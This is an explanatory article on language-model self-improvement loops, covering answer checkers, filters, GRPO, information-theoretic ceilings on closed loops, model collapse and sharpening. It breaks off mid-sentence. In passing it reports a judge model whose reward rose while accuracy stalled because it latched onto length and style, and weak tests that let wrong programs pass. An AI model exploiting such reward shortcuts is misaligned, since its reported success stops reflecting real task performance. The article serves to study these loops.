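# Where new information enters language model self-improvement, and what filters contribute

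## What is a self-improvement loop, and where can something new enter it?

In a self-improvement loop, a language model produces outputs, a rule selects or rewards some of them, further training shifts the model towards those, and the cycle repeats. Developers use such loops mainly for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check answers easily. One motive is that expert-written training data is slow and expensive to make. Another, given in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), is that a model may have little left to learn from human feedback once it does a task about as well as people do.

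If a model trains on text it wrote itself, it is hard to see how the training could give it anything it did not already have. A good way to find out is to follow a single problem around the loop and note what goes into the result besides the model.

### One problem, one round

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, about 8,500 school word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The question is how many cookies each person eats, and the reference answer is 6, because 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 and 96 / 16 = 6.

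Suppose a model writes eight solutions. Two calculate the 96 cookies, divide, and get 6. One adds 4 and 2 and also gets 6. The other five contain common mistakes: not multiplying by 12 (0.5), counting only one batch (1.5), treating a batch as one dozen (3), treating a dozen as ten (5), and stopping at 96 without dividing. A short program compares the final number in each solution with the stored answer, 6, and keeps the three that match. Training then makes those three texts more probable, the model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

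In a self-improvement loop, a proposer sets problems, a solver attempts them, and a verifier judges the attempts. In this example, people wrote the problems, the model attempts them, and a few lines of code check its answers. One model may play all three roles, and a model that judges its own answers can improve up to a point. A filter is any rule that decides which outputs to keep or reward, so a verifier is a filter meant to check correctness. The source is whatever supplies the problems, candidate answers, documents or observations that the filter acts on.

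In the cookie round, which people would ordinarily call "self-training", the model contributed only the steps of the solution. People wrote the problem and supplied its answer, 6. Cobbe and colleagues' quality control, which relied on agreement between workers' answers, brought the share of broken problems below an estimated 2%. Without the stored 6, the checking program could not distinguish a solution that ends in 6 from one that ends in 5.

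The usual definitions allow for this. Yang and colleagues require that the loop run without ongoing human annotation, but they explicitly allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models in it. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call training material synthetic when an automated process produced it, even if the prompts and final answers came from real datasets. The terms "self" and "synthetic" therefore describe what produced the text, without specifying where its information came from.

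### The entry points

Something that the model did not have can enter a loop at six places.

- Problem statements fix what the model practises. Those in GSM8K take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic, so a loop that runs on them alone can practise little else.
- Reference answers settle which outputs count as right. The stored 6 is a single number, yet it sorts all eight solutions.
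- The filter's verdicts can carry information even where nobody has stored an answer. A proof checker can accept a proof that no person has ever written down, and a set of tests can accept a program in the same way.
- Documents and tools supply facts and exact results. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems that feed search results, program traces and test outcomes back to the model. They add that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its criticism of its own work cannot identify what is missing.
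- A stronger teacher can write the candidate solutions. In the procedure that *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) sets out, a model such as GPT-4 writes several solutions per problem and the filter discards those that miss the reference answer. The student then learns from the teacher's working and from the human answers at once.
- Experimental results can settle what nobody knew beforehand. Li and colleagues mention loops that write high-performance computing routines, check that each version is correct, and select among them by measured running time.

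Real loops mix these, as in an example from Tayal and colleagues in which a coding agent tries to fix a bug a user reported in a software project. The user's report defines the goal, the project's test suite provides the reward, and error messages guide each revision. Developers can later train the model on the successful and failed attempts.

An outside signal is anything in the loop that carries information about the task that was not in the model's past training data. A loop is open if it has such a signal and closed if it doesn't. Li and colleagues argue that a closed loop cannot gain information about its task. Whether something counts as outside depends on the model. For example, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that GPT-4's pre-training data included part of GSM8K, so a stored answer from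 that part may give GPT-4 no new information.

Random sampling is deliberately left off the list. Writing eight solutions instead of one adds variety, but it adds no information about cookies until something selects among them.

### Three ways to update the model

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives to the output $y$ after the prompt $x$. The simplest form of training is imitation of given answers, or supervised fine-tuning:

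$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a dataset of prompts with their target outputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. All new information comes from this dataset. For the problem about Beth's cookies, $y$ would be the human-written solution, and training would raise its probability word by word.

Imitation of filtered samples replaces the writer's solution with the model's own:

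$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[a(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The samples come from $\pi_t$, the model at the time of sampling, and $a(x,y)$ is 1 if the filter accepts the output and 0 if not. Three of the eight cookie solutions become training text, and the other five have no effect on training. The solution that added 4 and 2 is among the three, and it gets the same weight as the two sound ones.

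*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is a well-known early self-improvement loop. It prompts a model with a few worked examples, has it write one solution per problem, and keeps the solutions whose final answers match the reference. It then fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on the kept solutions and uses the result to write the next set. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reached 10.1% on GSM8K this way, compared with 3.1% with worked examples in the prompt and no training, and 5.8% after training to give final answers directly. These scores are low by present standards, and the gain over 5.8% combines the effect of the loop with that of writing out steps, which the directly trained model did not do.

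Zelikman and colleagues also found that improvement ends when the model stops solving new training problems, because a failed problem yields no accepted text. To address this, they showed the model the right answer, asked for steps that lead to it, and trained on those steps with the hint removed. The reference answer then enters the loop as both a check and a hint. The hints sped up learning on their arithmetic task but hardly helped on GSM8K, where the score with them was 10.7%. The final GSM8K training set with hints covered 28.7% of the problems, and the hinted solutions accounted for only half a percentage point of that. The loop had access to the rest of the human-written problems, but they gave the final model no training text. Later variants, several of which *RL-STaR* (2024) lists, changed individual parts of the method. V-STaR, for instance, trains a verifier on both correct and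 incorrect solutions.

Yuan and colleagues studied a simpler version called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A fine-tuned LLaMA model wrote 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. A program dropped those with a wrong answer or a miscalculated equation, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% after training on the human-written solutions alone and 41.7% after training on both those and its own filtered solutions. Even this stricter filter would keep the bad cookie solution, because the arithmetic in it, 4 + 2 = 6, is correct.

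Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also learns from the rejected outputs. The verifier gives each of $G$ sampled outputs a reward $r_i$, say 1 for a match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that output did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

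The weights then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the change in weights that most quickly makes output $y_i$ more probable. With three rewards of 1 and five of 0 the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted solution gets an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77, so training pushes the wrong answers down as well as the accepted ones up. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

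*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this group-normalised advantage as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. DeepSeek later applied GRPO at larger scale in its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (*OR Else*, 2026). The *DeepSeekMath* experiment drew 64 samples for each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a trained reward model rather than an answer checker. But that reward model was trained on labels based on answer checks, so information from the reference answers still entered the loop indirectly.

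Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems that the model solves almost always or almost never, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65. If all eight fail, however, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zelikman and colleagues encountered the same stall.

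*DeepSeekMath* also puts the three methods into one formula. Each method multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ for an output by a coefficient: always 1 for imitation, 1 or 0 for filtered imitation, and the advantage (plus a term for the drift penalty) for GRPO. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, filtered imitation worked better when the samples came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model, and GRPO did better still. The comparison with GRPO is confounded, because GRPO used the reward model and filtered imitation used the answer check.

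### Bits, error rates and pass@k

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Two of the eight cookie solutions have sound reasoning, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a solution picked at random is sound. Knowing the checker's verdict reduces this to 0.34 bits on average, because all the solutions it rejects have bad reasoning, as do a third of those it accepts. The mutual information between verdict and soundness is the difference, 0.47 bits.

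A filter's true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If "correct" means sound reasoning, the cookie checker accepts both sound solutions (a true-positive rate of 100%) and one of the six unsound ones (a false-positive rate of 17%). If "correct" means only that the final number is right, the same checker makes no mistakes. An error rate therefore means little unless we specify what the filter is supposed to detect. Some tasks make false positives more likely. Zelikman and colleagues note that on five-way multiple-choice questions, about 20% of random guesses pass the filter regardless of the reasoning.

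The quantity pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this expression over all problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For the cookie problem, judged by final answers, $n$ is 8 and $c$ is 3, so pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@2 is 0.64. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues studied, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

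### A poor filter or a poor source

Either the filter or the source could limit a loop's performance. The filter may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones, or the source may contain nothing worth selecting.

A variant of Codex shows both shortfalls, though in choosing answers rather than in training. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of its 100 samples passed the tests. When Chen and colleagues picked the sample with the highest average log-probability, that sample passed on 44.5% of the problems. No filter could have helped on the 22.5% of problems where every sample failed, but on another 33% this filter missed a sample that passed.

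Weak filters let bad material through. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that using 80 times as many tests on the same programming problems lowered models' measured pass@1 by up to 19.3%. In a loop that filtered with only the original tests, the programs that failed only the added tests would have become training text. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more freely to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

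Evidence that the source limits the loop is just as old. Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about five of them differed in their equations. The researchers found diminishing returns from further sampling, which they attributed to the lack of new questions. With the same filter, pooling solutions from several LLaMA models raised the score from 41.7% to 49.3%. The wider source therefore helped, but some of the added solutions came from larger models, so the loop had also gained a stronger teacher.

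## Why can a closed loop not gain information, and how much does an outside signal add?

Yuan and colleagues raised a test score by pooling several models' solutions, but a test score cannot separate the effect of extra variety from that of a larger model's knowledge. Information theory measures such contributions in a common unit, the bit, and sets a limit on what a loop can achieve without them.

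A small game makes the limit concrete. Someone has chosen a secret rule for accepting or rejecting whole numbers, and a model has to learn it. Four rules are equally likely: accept even numbers, accept multiples of 3, accept odd numbers, or accept numbers above 10. Picking one of four equal possibilities takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The training data consist of a single fact, that the rule accepts 6. This excludes odd numbers and numbers above 10, so the data supply 1 bit and leave 1 bit missing. (If the rule had rejected 6, the other two rules would have remained, so the fact is worth 1 bit either way.)

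### The ceiling on a closed loop

Write $X$ for the task (here, the secret rule), $D$ for the training data and $Z$ for the trained model. $I(X;D)$ is the mutual information between task and data, which is 1 bit in the game. The conditional version, $I(X;Z \mid D)$, is the number of bits that $Z$ adds about $X$ for someone who already has $D$. By the chain rule of information theory, we can count the information in the pair $(D,Z)$ one item at a time, in either order. Starting with the data gives

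$$I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z\mid D)$$

and starting with the model gives

$$I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D\mid Z)$$

Training combines the data with random numbers, for example in the initial weights and the order of the examples, and those random numbers have nothing to do with $X$. Someone who has the data therefore learns nothing more about the task from the model, so $I(X;Z\mid D)=0$. Since both sums count the same pair, rearranging gives

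$$I(X;Z) = I(X;D) - I(X;D\mid Z) \le I(X;D)$$

because mutual information is never negative. This is the data processing inequality. The subtracted term is whatever the data held about the task that training failed to preserve.

Li and colleagues apply the inequality to a loop in which a model $Z_t$ writes a dataset and the next model, $Z_{t+1}$, learns from that dataset alone. Everything after $Z_t$ comes from $Z_t$ and random numbers, so $Z_t$ now takes the place of the data:

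$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

Most real loops keep training the existing weights instead of starting afresh. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same inequality for that case. It holds because a model together with text it wrote contains no more information about the task than the model alone. The limit would be looser for a closed loop that restarted from the original pre-trained model in every round, as STaR does. No round could exceed the information in the original model, but a later round might recover information that an earlier one had lost.

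In the game, suppose the model guesses "even numbers", writes a thousand numbers labelled to match, and trains on them. It is now certain of its rule, but its chance of being right is still one half, so it has not gained the missing bit.

Test scores can rise in a closed loop even though information cannot. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In R-Zero, one model writes questions, and the most frequent answer among a solver's attempts serves as the label. Accuracy on held-out problems rose until round 4 and later declined. The early gain is consistent with the inequality because a model can hold the information needed for an answer and still rarely produce that answer. Sharpening makes such answers more frequent. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), more computation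 can also improve access to what fixed data already imply. A developer who uses the held-out scores to choose the round 4 model lets information from the reference answers into the loop, but choosing one round out of 15 conveys at most 3.9 bits.

Wang and colleagues propose a warning sign for the decline. They fit a small language model to one round's text and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. This "learnable information gain" reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Despite its name, it measures how unfamiliar the new text is, so nonsense would also raise it. In a closed loop, the model gains no information about the task even when the value is large.

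### Model collapse

The inequality rules out a gain in information but does not require a loss. Li and colleagues still predict that a closed loop will end in model collapse, arguing that finite samples and imperfect training lose some information in each round. These sampling and training errors cause all of the loss.

The term "model collapse" comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the two main causes that Shumailov and colleagues identified. Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, and a model may be too simple to represent the original distribution. Rare outputs disappear first, and after many generations almost all variety is gone.

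If a word should make up one in every thousand words, a model that writes a thousand words has a 37% chance of never using it. If the word never appears, a successor that estimates probabilities by counting words in that text gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

Seddik and colleagues prove that this process runs to the end in a simplified language model, which learns the probability of each next word in a given context by counting. Let $n$ be the number of samples per generation and $S_m$ the expected sum of the squared word probabilities at generation $m$. The sum reaches 1 when the model always writes the same word. If each generation trains only on the output of the last,

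$$S_m = 1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^m (1-S_0)$$

With two equally likely words, $S_0$ is 0.5, and with 100 samples per generation $S_m$ reaches 0.82 after 100 generations. Eventually only one word survives. Each word's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability, so the average over many runs still matches the original distribution, even though each run loses the original spread. In this two-word case, the paper's bounds put the average time to total collapse between 100 and 4,951 generations, and its simulations suggest that the average is closer to 100.

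Seddik and colleagues regard training on purely synthetic data as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. The usual reply to the collapse result is that a loop can stay stable if developers add synthetic data to the real data, and that collapse comes from replacing the real data. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) for this finding.

The data processing inequality shows why keeping the original data $D$ can prevent collapse. If $D$ remains in the training set, the next model learns from $D$ as well as from its predecessor's output, so it can hold up to $I(X;D)$ of information about the task, however much its predecessor has forgotten. The loop is still closed, because it adds no information about the task beyond what $D$ held, but it need not decay. Collapse therefore requires a closed loop that also discards its original data. The safe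 amount of synthetic text is less settled. Seddik and colleagues derive an upper limit for a fixed stock of real data, and they advise using considerably less synthetic data than real data.

A filter can deteriorate in the same way. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that inferred what a user wanted from a conversation, then decided whether a response complied. They repeatedly trained it on its own previous judgements, with no rubric written by anyone else. Its acceptance rate fell in every iteration until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it judged stayed the same and each critique looked plausible on its own. The case comes from ongoing work, and they give no figures. It fits the claim that a judge without an outside reference can drift, but the inequality does not explain why the drift was towards rejection rather than acceptance.

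### What an outside signal can add

Now let the loop receive a signal $S$, such as the verdicts of a checker. If the next model depends only on the current model, the signal and random numbers, the pair $(Z_t,S)$ takes the place of the data. The ceiling is then the information in that pair, which the chain rule splits into two terms:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The extra term is the information the signal carries about the task beyond what the model already contains. Li and colleagues call a loop open if $I(X;S\mid D)>0$, meaning that the signal adds information beyond the data. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain, and the model may gain much less from training.

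In the game, a checker that knows the secret rule could judge the model's answer about one number. The number 8 fits only one of the two remaining rules, because it is even but not a multiple of 3, so a perfect check identifies the secret rule and adds 1 bit. The number 12 fits both rules, so even a perfect check adds nothing.

Suppose the checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is

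$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and a check about 8 now adds $1-h(0.1)=0.53$ bits.

| Number in question | Perfect check | Check wrong 10% of the time | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the rules disagree) | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| 12 (the rules agree) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A check therefore needs both a good question and an informative filter to add much information. Repeating a check helps only if the errors are independent. With independent errors, a second check of 8 would raise the total to 0.74 bits, but it would add nothing if the checker simply repeated its first verdict. The error rate a loop can tolerate depends on more than this count of bits.

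*SCOPE* (2026) uses a similar quantity to design training for open-ended tasks. One model reads a document and writes a task, a judge builds a marking rubric from the same document, and the solver sees only the task and has to find the rest by searching. The conditional mutual information between rubric and document, given the task, represents what the solver could learn. In practice it shrinks as the solver improves, so the task-writer has to keep finding tasks where a gap remains. Because this quantity is conditional on the task alone, it doesn't account for what the solver already knows. If the solver had memorised the document during pre-training, the rubric would still depend on the document, but the solver could learn nothing new from it. The term that matters for learning, $I(X;S\mid Z_t)$, is conditional on the model.

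### How many bits a verdict carries

A verdict cannot convey more information than the uncertainty about its outcome. If a model passes a check with probability $p$, an accept-or-reject verdict therefore carries at most $h(p)$ bits, where $h$ is the binary entropy. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this limit with the $-\log_2 p$ bits a model gains when a teacher gives it the right answer and the model had assigned that answer probability $p$.

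| Pass rate | Verdict on an attempt, at most | Being given the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 10 bits |

At a pass rate of one in a thousand, an acceptance carries about 10 bits, but 999 of every thousand verdicts are rejections, which carry 0.0014 bits each. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, records Rishabh Agarwal's point that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one. This is true of a single verdict, but the average over all verdicts never exceeds 1 bit. According to the essay on Patel's site, if every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model learning from scratch spends most of its training at pass rates so low that verdicts carry almost no information.

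Even these figures can be too high, because verdicts on the same problem provide overlapping information. For the problem about Beth's cookies, three acceptances in eight attempts give a limit of 0.95 bits per verdict, or 7.6 bits in all. But every verdict depends on the same stored number. Suppose the spread of the model's answers reflects its uncertainty about that number, with a probability of 3/8 for 6 and 1/8 for each of the five others. Then the stored number provides 2.4 bits, and further attempts cannot extract more than that. Li and colleagues make a related argument for preferring varied prompts to a large volume of data, since a second verdict on the same output from the same deterministic check adds no information.

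### Estimates for reinforcement learning

Most estimates published in 2025 and 2026 start with one bit per episode (one complete attempt). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* contrasts this with supervised learning, in which the information grows with the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). For its own training of a Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 samples each, the paper estimates at most 320,000 bits. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes, it estimates 5.3 million bits. Both totals count every sample as a full bit, although the samples for one problem share one reference answer.

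They predicted from this that reinforcement learning needs very little capacity in the weights. They tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Even the smallest version, with 3 million parameters, did as well on mathematics problems as training the full model.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of 16 bits each on top of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. This update can hold at most 208 bits of information. Reinforcement learning with it reached 91% on GSM8K, and imitation of given solutions reached 83%. Training used 7,500 problems, with four samples per problem and three passes, which makes 90,000 verdicts. At one bit per verdict, the nominal ceiling is 90,000 bits, of which the weights retained at most about 0.2%.

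The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper reports the untrained model's score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the main results table. Morris and colleagues also note that similar problems may have appeared in Qwen models' pre-training data. With those reservations, the experiment is good evidence that a few hundred bits can redirect a capable model, but poor evidence that they can teach arithmetic.

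In another test, researchers in the AI group at the investment firm Bridgewater compressed the effect of reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model into a few kilobytes (*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, 2026). The compressed models' guaranteed accuracy on new problems of the same kind still exceeded the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning by 9–51% across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

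The number of tokens needed to obtain each bit seems to differ greatly between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that pre-training offers about 3 bits per token for most of its course. A reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens that is marked only as a success or failure at the end offers less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a software task of a million tokens offers less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord describes these figures as upper limits. He also concedes that many of the bits in internet text are worth little, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas success or failure is nearly always relevant.

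*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) answers Ord by starting from that concession. It argues that a reward carries few bits, all of them about the task, while the useful part of next-word prediction is lost among incidental detail. Reinforcement learning should then work well if the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the base model already does, and fail at something like learning a language from nothing. The essay is explicitly speculative, but the 13-parameter experiment is what one would expect if it were right. The same count of bits is compatible with both Ord's position and the essay's.

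### Teachers and written feedback

The limit of one bit per episode comes from giving a single yes-or-no reward. *sft v rl* records Susan Zhang's objection that rewards for individual tokens let the information grow with the length of the output. A teacher that specifies the right token at each step from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to 16.6 bits per token, or up to 16,600 bits for a 1,000-token solution.

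A teaching signal can carry a lot of information without adding anything new. In Bridgewater's pipeline, a large-capacity teacher trained by reinforcement learning guided the tiny student token by token. Training the student directly on the rewards instead lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15% on average. But the teacher came from the same base model and the same kind of rewards, so it added no new source of knowledge about the tasks. Its detailed feedback made existing information easier for a small update to absorb. A teacher trained on other data could do that and also supply new information.

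Written critiques fall between a verdict and a full solution in how much information they add. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods on a scale of compression, from those that keep whole critiques to those that reduce a judgement to one number. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that training converged in less than half the steps when the system could see critiques of its earlier failures. The paper attributes the speedup to greater mutual information between the enriched input and the best action, but it assumes this increase without measuring it. The result therefore shows that the critiques helped, but not how many bits they added.

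In the game, a long letter from someone who knows the secret rule gives the model only 1 bit of information, because that is all it lacks. If the model writes the letter itself from the same single fact, the letter adds no information, however detailed it is.

### Information about the output and information about the task

Li and colleagues also try to explain why some outside signals teach more efficiently than others. Let $Q$ be the prompt and $Y$ the model's output. Sort all possible outputs into classes that the evaluation treats as equivalent, such as correct and incorrect, and write $[Y]$ for the class of $Y$. Since the output determines its class, the chain rule gives

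$$I(Y;S\mid Q) = I([Y];S\mid Q) + I(Y;S\mid [Y],Q)$$

They call the first term on the right the task-relevant gain and the other the within-class gain. If a theorem has 1,024 equally good proofs, a reference proof carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits that only single out one of them, while a verdict of "correct" carries none. On this account, rewards for correctness generalise better than imitation because less of their information is about incidental choices. Morris and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for why imitation needed a larger update in their experiment.

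The decomposition is valid, but it does not include $X$. It measures how closely a signal is tied to the output that the model happened to write, which can be more or less than the signal's information about the task. In the game, suppose the model says "accepted" and "rejected" equally often about 8, and the judge is another model that has guessed "even numbers" from the same single fact. The output fully determines the verdict, so $I(Y;S\mid Q)$ is 1 bit, and the theorem counts all of it as task-relevant. But $I(X;S\mid D)$ is zero, because the judge was only guessing. Now suppose the model always says "accepted" about 8 and the checker is perfect. The output never varies, so $I(Y;S\mid Q)$ is zero, but the verdict identifies the rule and adds the missing bit.

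The choice of classes also matters. If we sort the cookie solutions by their final number, a soundly reasoned solution and one that adds 4 to 2 both fall in the class of correct answers. Under the theorem, the difference between them is then an incidental detail, even though it is what a model would learn from a well-written reference solution.

Li and colleagues support their account with cases from their own work. In one, they trained a judge on correct solutions from one family of models and incorrect solutions from another. The judge learned to recognise length and style, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy stalled. Balancing the sources fixed the problem. The case supports their view that learning favours whichever pattern is easiest to exploit, though they acknowledge that this view does not follow from the decomposition alone.

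In another case they had a judge score 1,000 responses 16 times each against lists of requirements, and only 24% of the responses received identical verdicts on every requirement all 16 times. Training with this judge still generalised well. One of their explanations is that the noise stays within classes, but a response was rewarded only if it met every requirement, so a single flipped verdict could move a good response into the wrong class. Their other explanation, that independent errors cancel over many samples, seems more likely.

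### Is a frozen copy an outside signal?

Many loops use a fixed model as judge. When the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model and nothing else has entered the loop, both the judge and the outputs it judges come only from $D$ and random numbers. Its verdicts therefore satisfy $I(X;S\mid D)=0$, and the loop is closed by Li and colleagues' own criterion, although they count frozen judges as external signals because they do not change with the model in training. In the game, the copy has the information that the rule accepts 6 but none that would settle the question about 8.

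The copy can still be useful, because the limit for a single round contains $I(X;S\mid Z_t)$, which is conditional on the current model and not on the data. If later training has made the current model forget that the rule accepts 6, the copy can reject answers that conflict with this fact and so restore the lost bit. The current model and the verdicts both descend from the starting model $Z_0$, however, so

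$$I(X;Z_t,S) \le I(X;Z_0)$$

Like real data kept in the training set, a frozen copy can prevent or reverse a decline, but it cannot raise the ceiling. Li and colleagues' drifting judge lacked this protection because each version learned from the one before.

They also cite a system from Anthropic in which one agent builds software and a separate, fixed evaluator assesses it, with large gains over a single agent doing both jobs. That comparison supports separating the roles, but it does not show whether the evaluator contributed knowledge or only consistency. A fixed evaluator adds new information if it learned from other data, applies a rubric that people wrote for the task, or runs the program and reports what happened. An evaluator that is only a copy of the starting model, with none of these additions, can improve on that model only by making better use of the information that model already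 has.

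## How can a model improve on its own judgement alone, and where does that stop?

A loop can improve a model a lot without new information. For example, if a model answers a question correctly in 20 of 50 attempts and can recognise its better attempts, training can make them more common without any reference answers.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They start from a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and a self-reward, which is any score for an output that comes from the model alone. Sharpening trains the model to produce the outputs with the highest self-reward. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole output:

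$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

A model can need training to produce the output it already rates as most probable, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it splits evenly between two endings, and after B it always continues the same way. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.40. For long outputs, finding the most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works, but calculating the probability of an existing text is easy. Huang and colleagues therefore describe sharpening as a way to extract "hidden knowledge" by computation, and they accept that it cannot create information.

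One way to sharpen a model is to sample $N$ outputs per prompt, keep the one with the highest log-probability, and fine-tune on the results. This is the filtered imitation that Yuan and colleagues used, with the model's own probabilities in place of the answer check. Another way is reinforcement learning with the self-reward and a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

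Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Ideal training raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a higher power.

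Suppose a problem has five possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.40 and each of the four wrong ones 0.15. With $\beta=1$ the power is 2, so the squares are 0.16 for the right answer and 0.0225 for each wrong one. These add up to 0.25, and dividing by that total raises the right answer's probability to 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

Suppose that one wrong answer has a probability of 0.45, the right one still has 0.40, and the other three have 0.05 each. The same procedure raises the first wrong answer's probability to 0.55.

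| Power | Right answer (four rivals at 0.15) | Right answer (one rival at 0.45) | The rival that began at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

With the strong rival, accuracy rises slightly at first, because the two leading answers both take probability from the three minor ones. A developer who tested the model at that point would see an improvement, even though the wrong answer was also becoming more likely. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so more sharpening cannot make the right answer the most probable one. After complete sharpening, accuracy equals the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer was right from the start. If 70 of 100 problems resemble the one with four weak rivals and 30 resemble the one with a strong rival, accuracy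 goes from 40% to 70% and stays there.

The example treats each answer as one output, but many solutions can lead to the same number. Suppose the right answer's 0.40 comes from eight solutions with a probability of 0.05 each, while each wrong answer comes from a single solution with a probability of 0.15. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions cuts the right answer's share from 0.40 to 0.18. A majority vote avoids this because it adds up all the solutions that end in the same answer before comparing answers.

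### How many samples sharpening needs

To train on its most probable output, a model has to produce that output at least once. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient,

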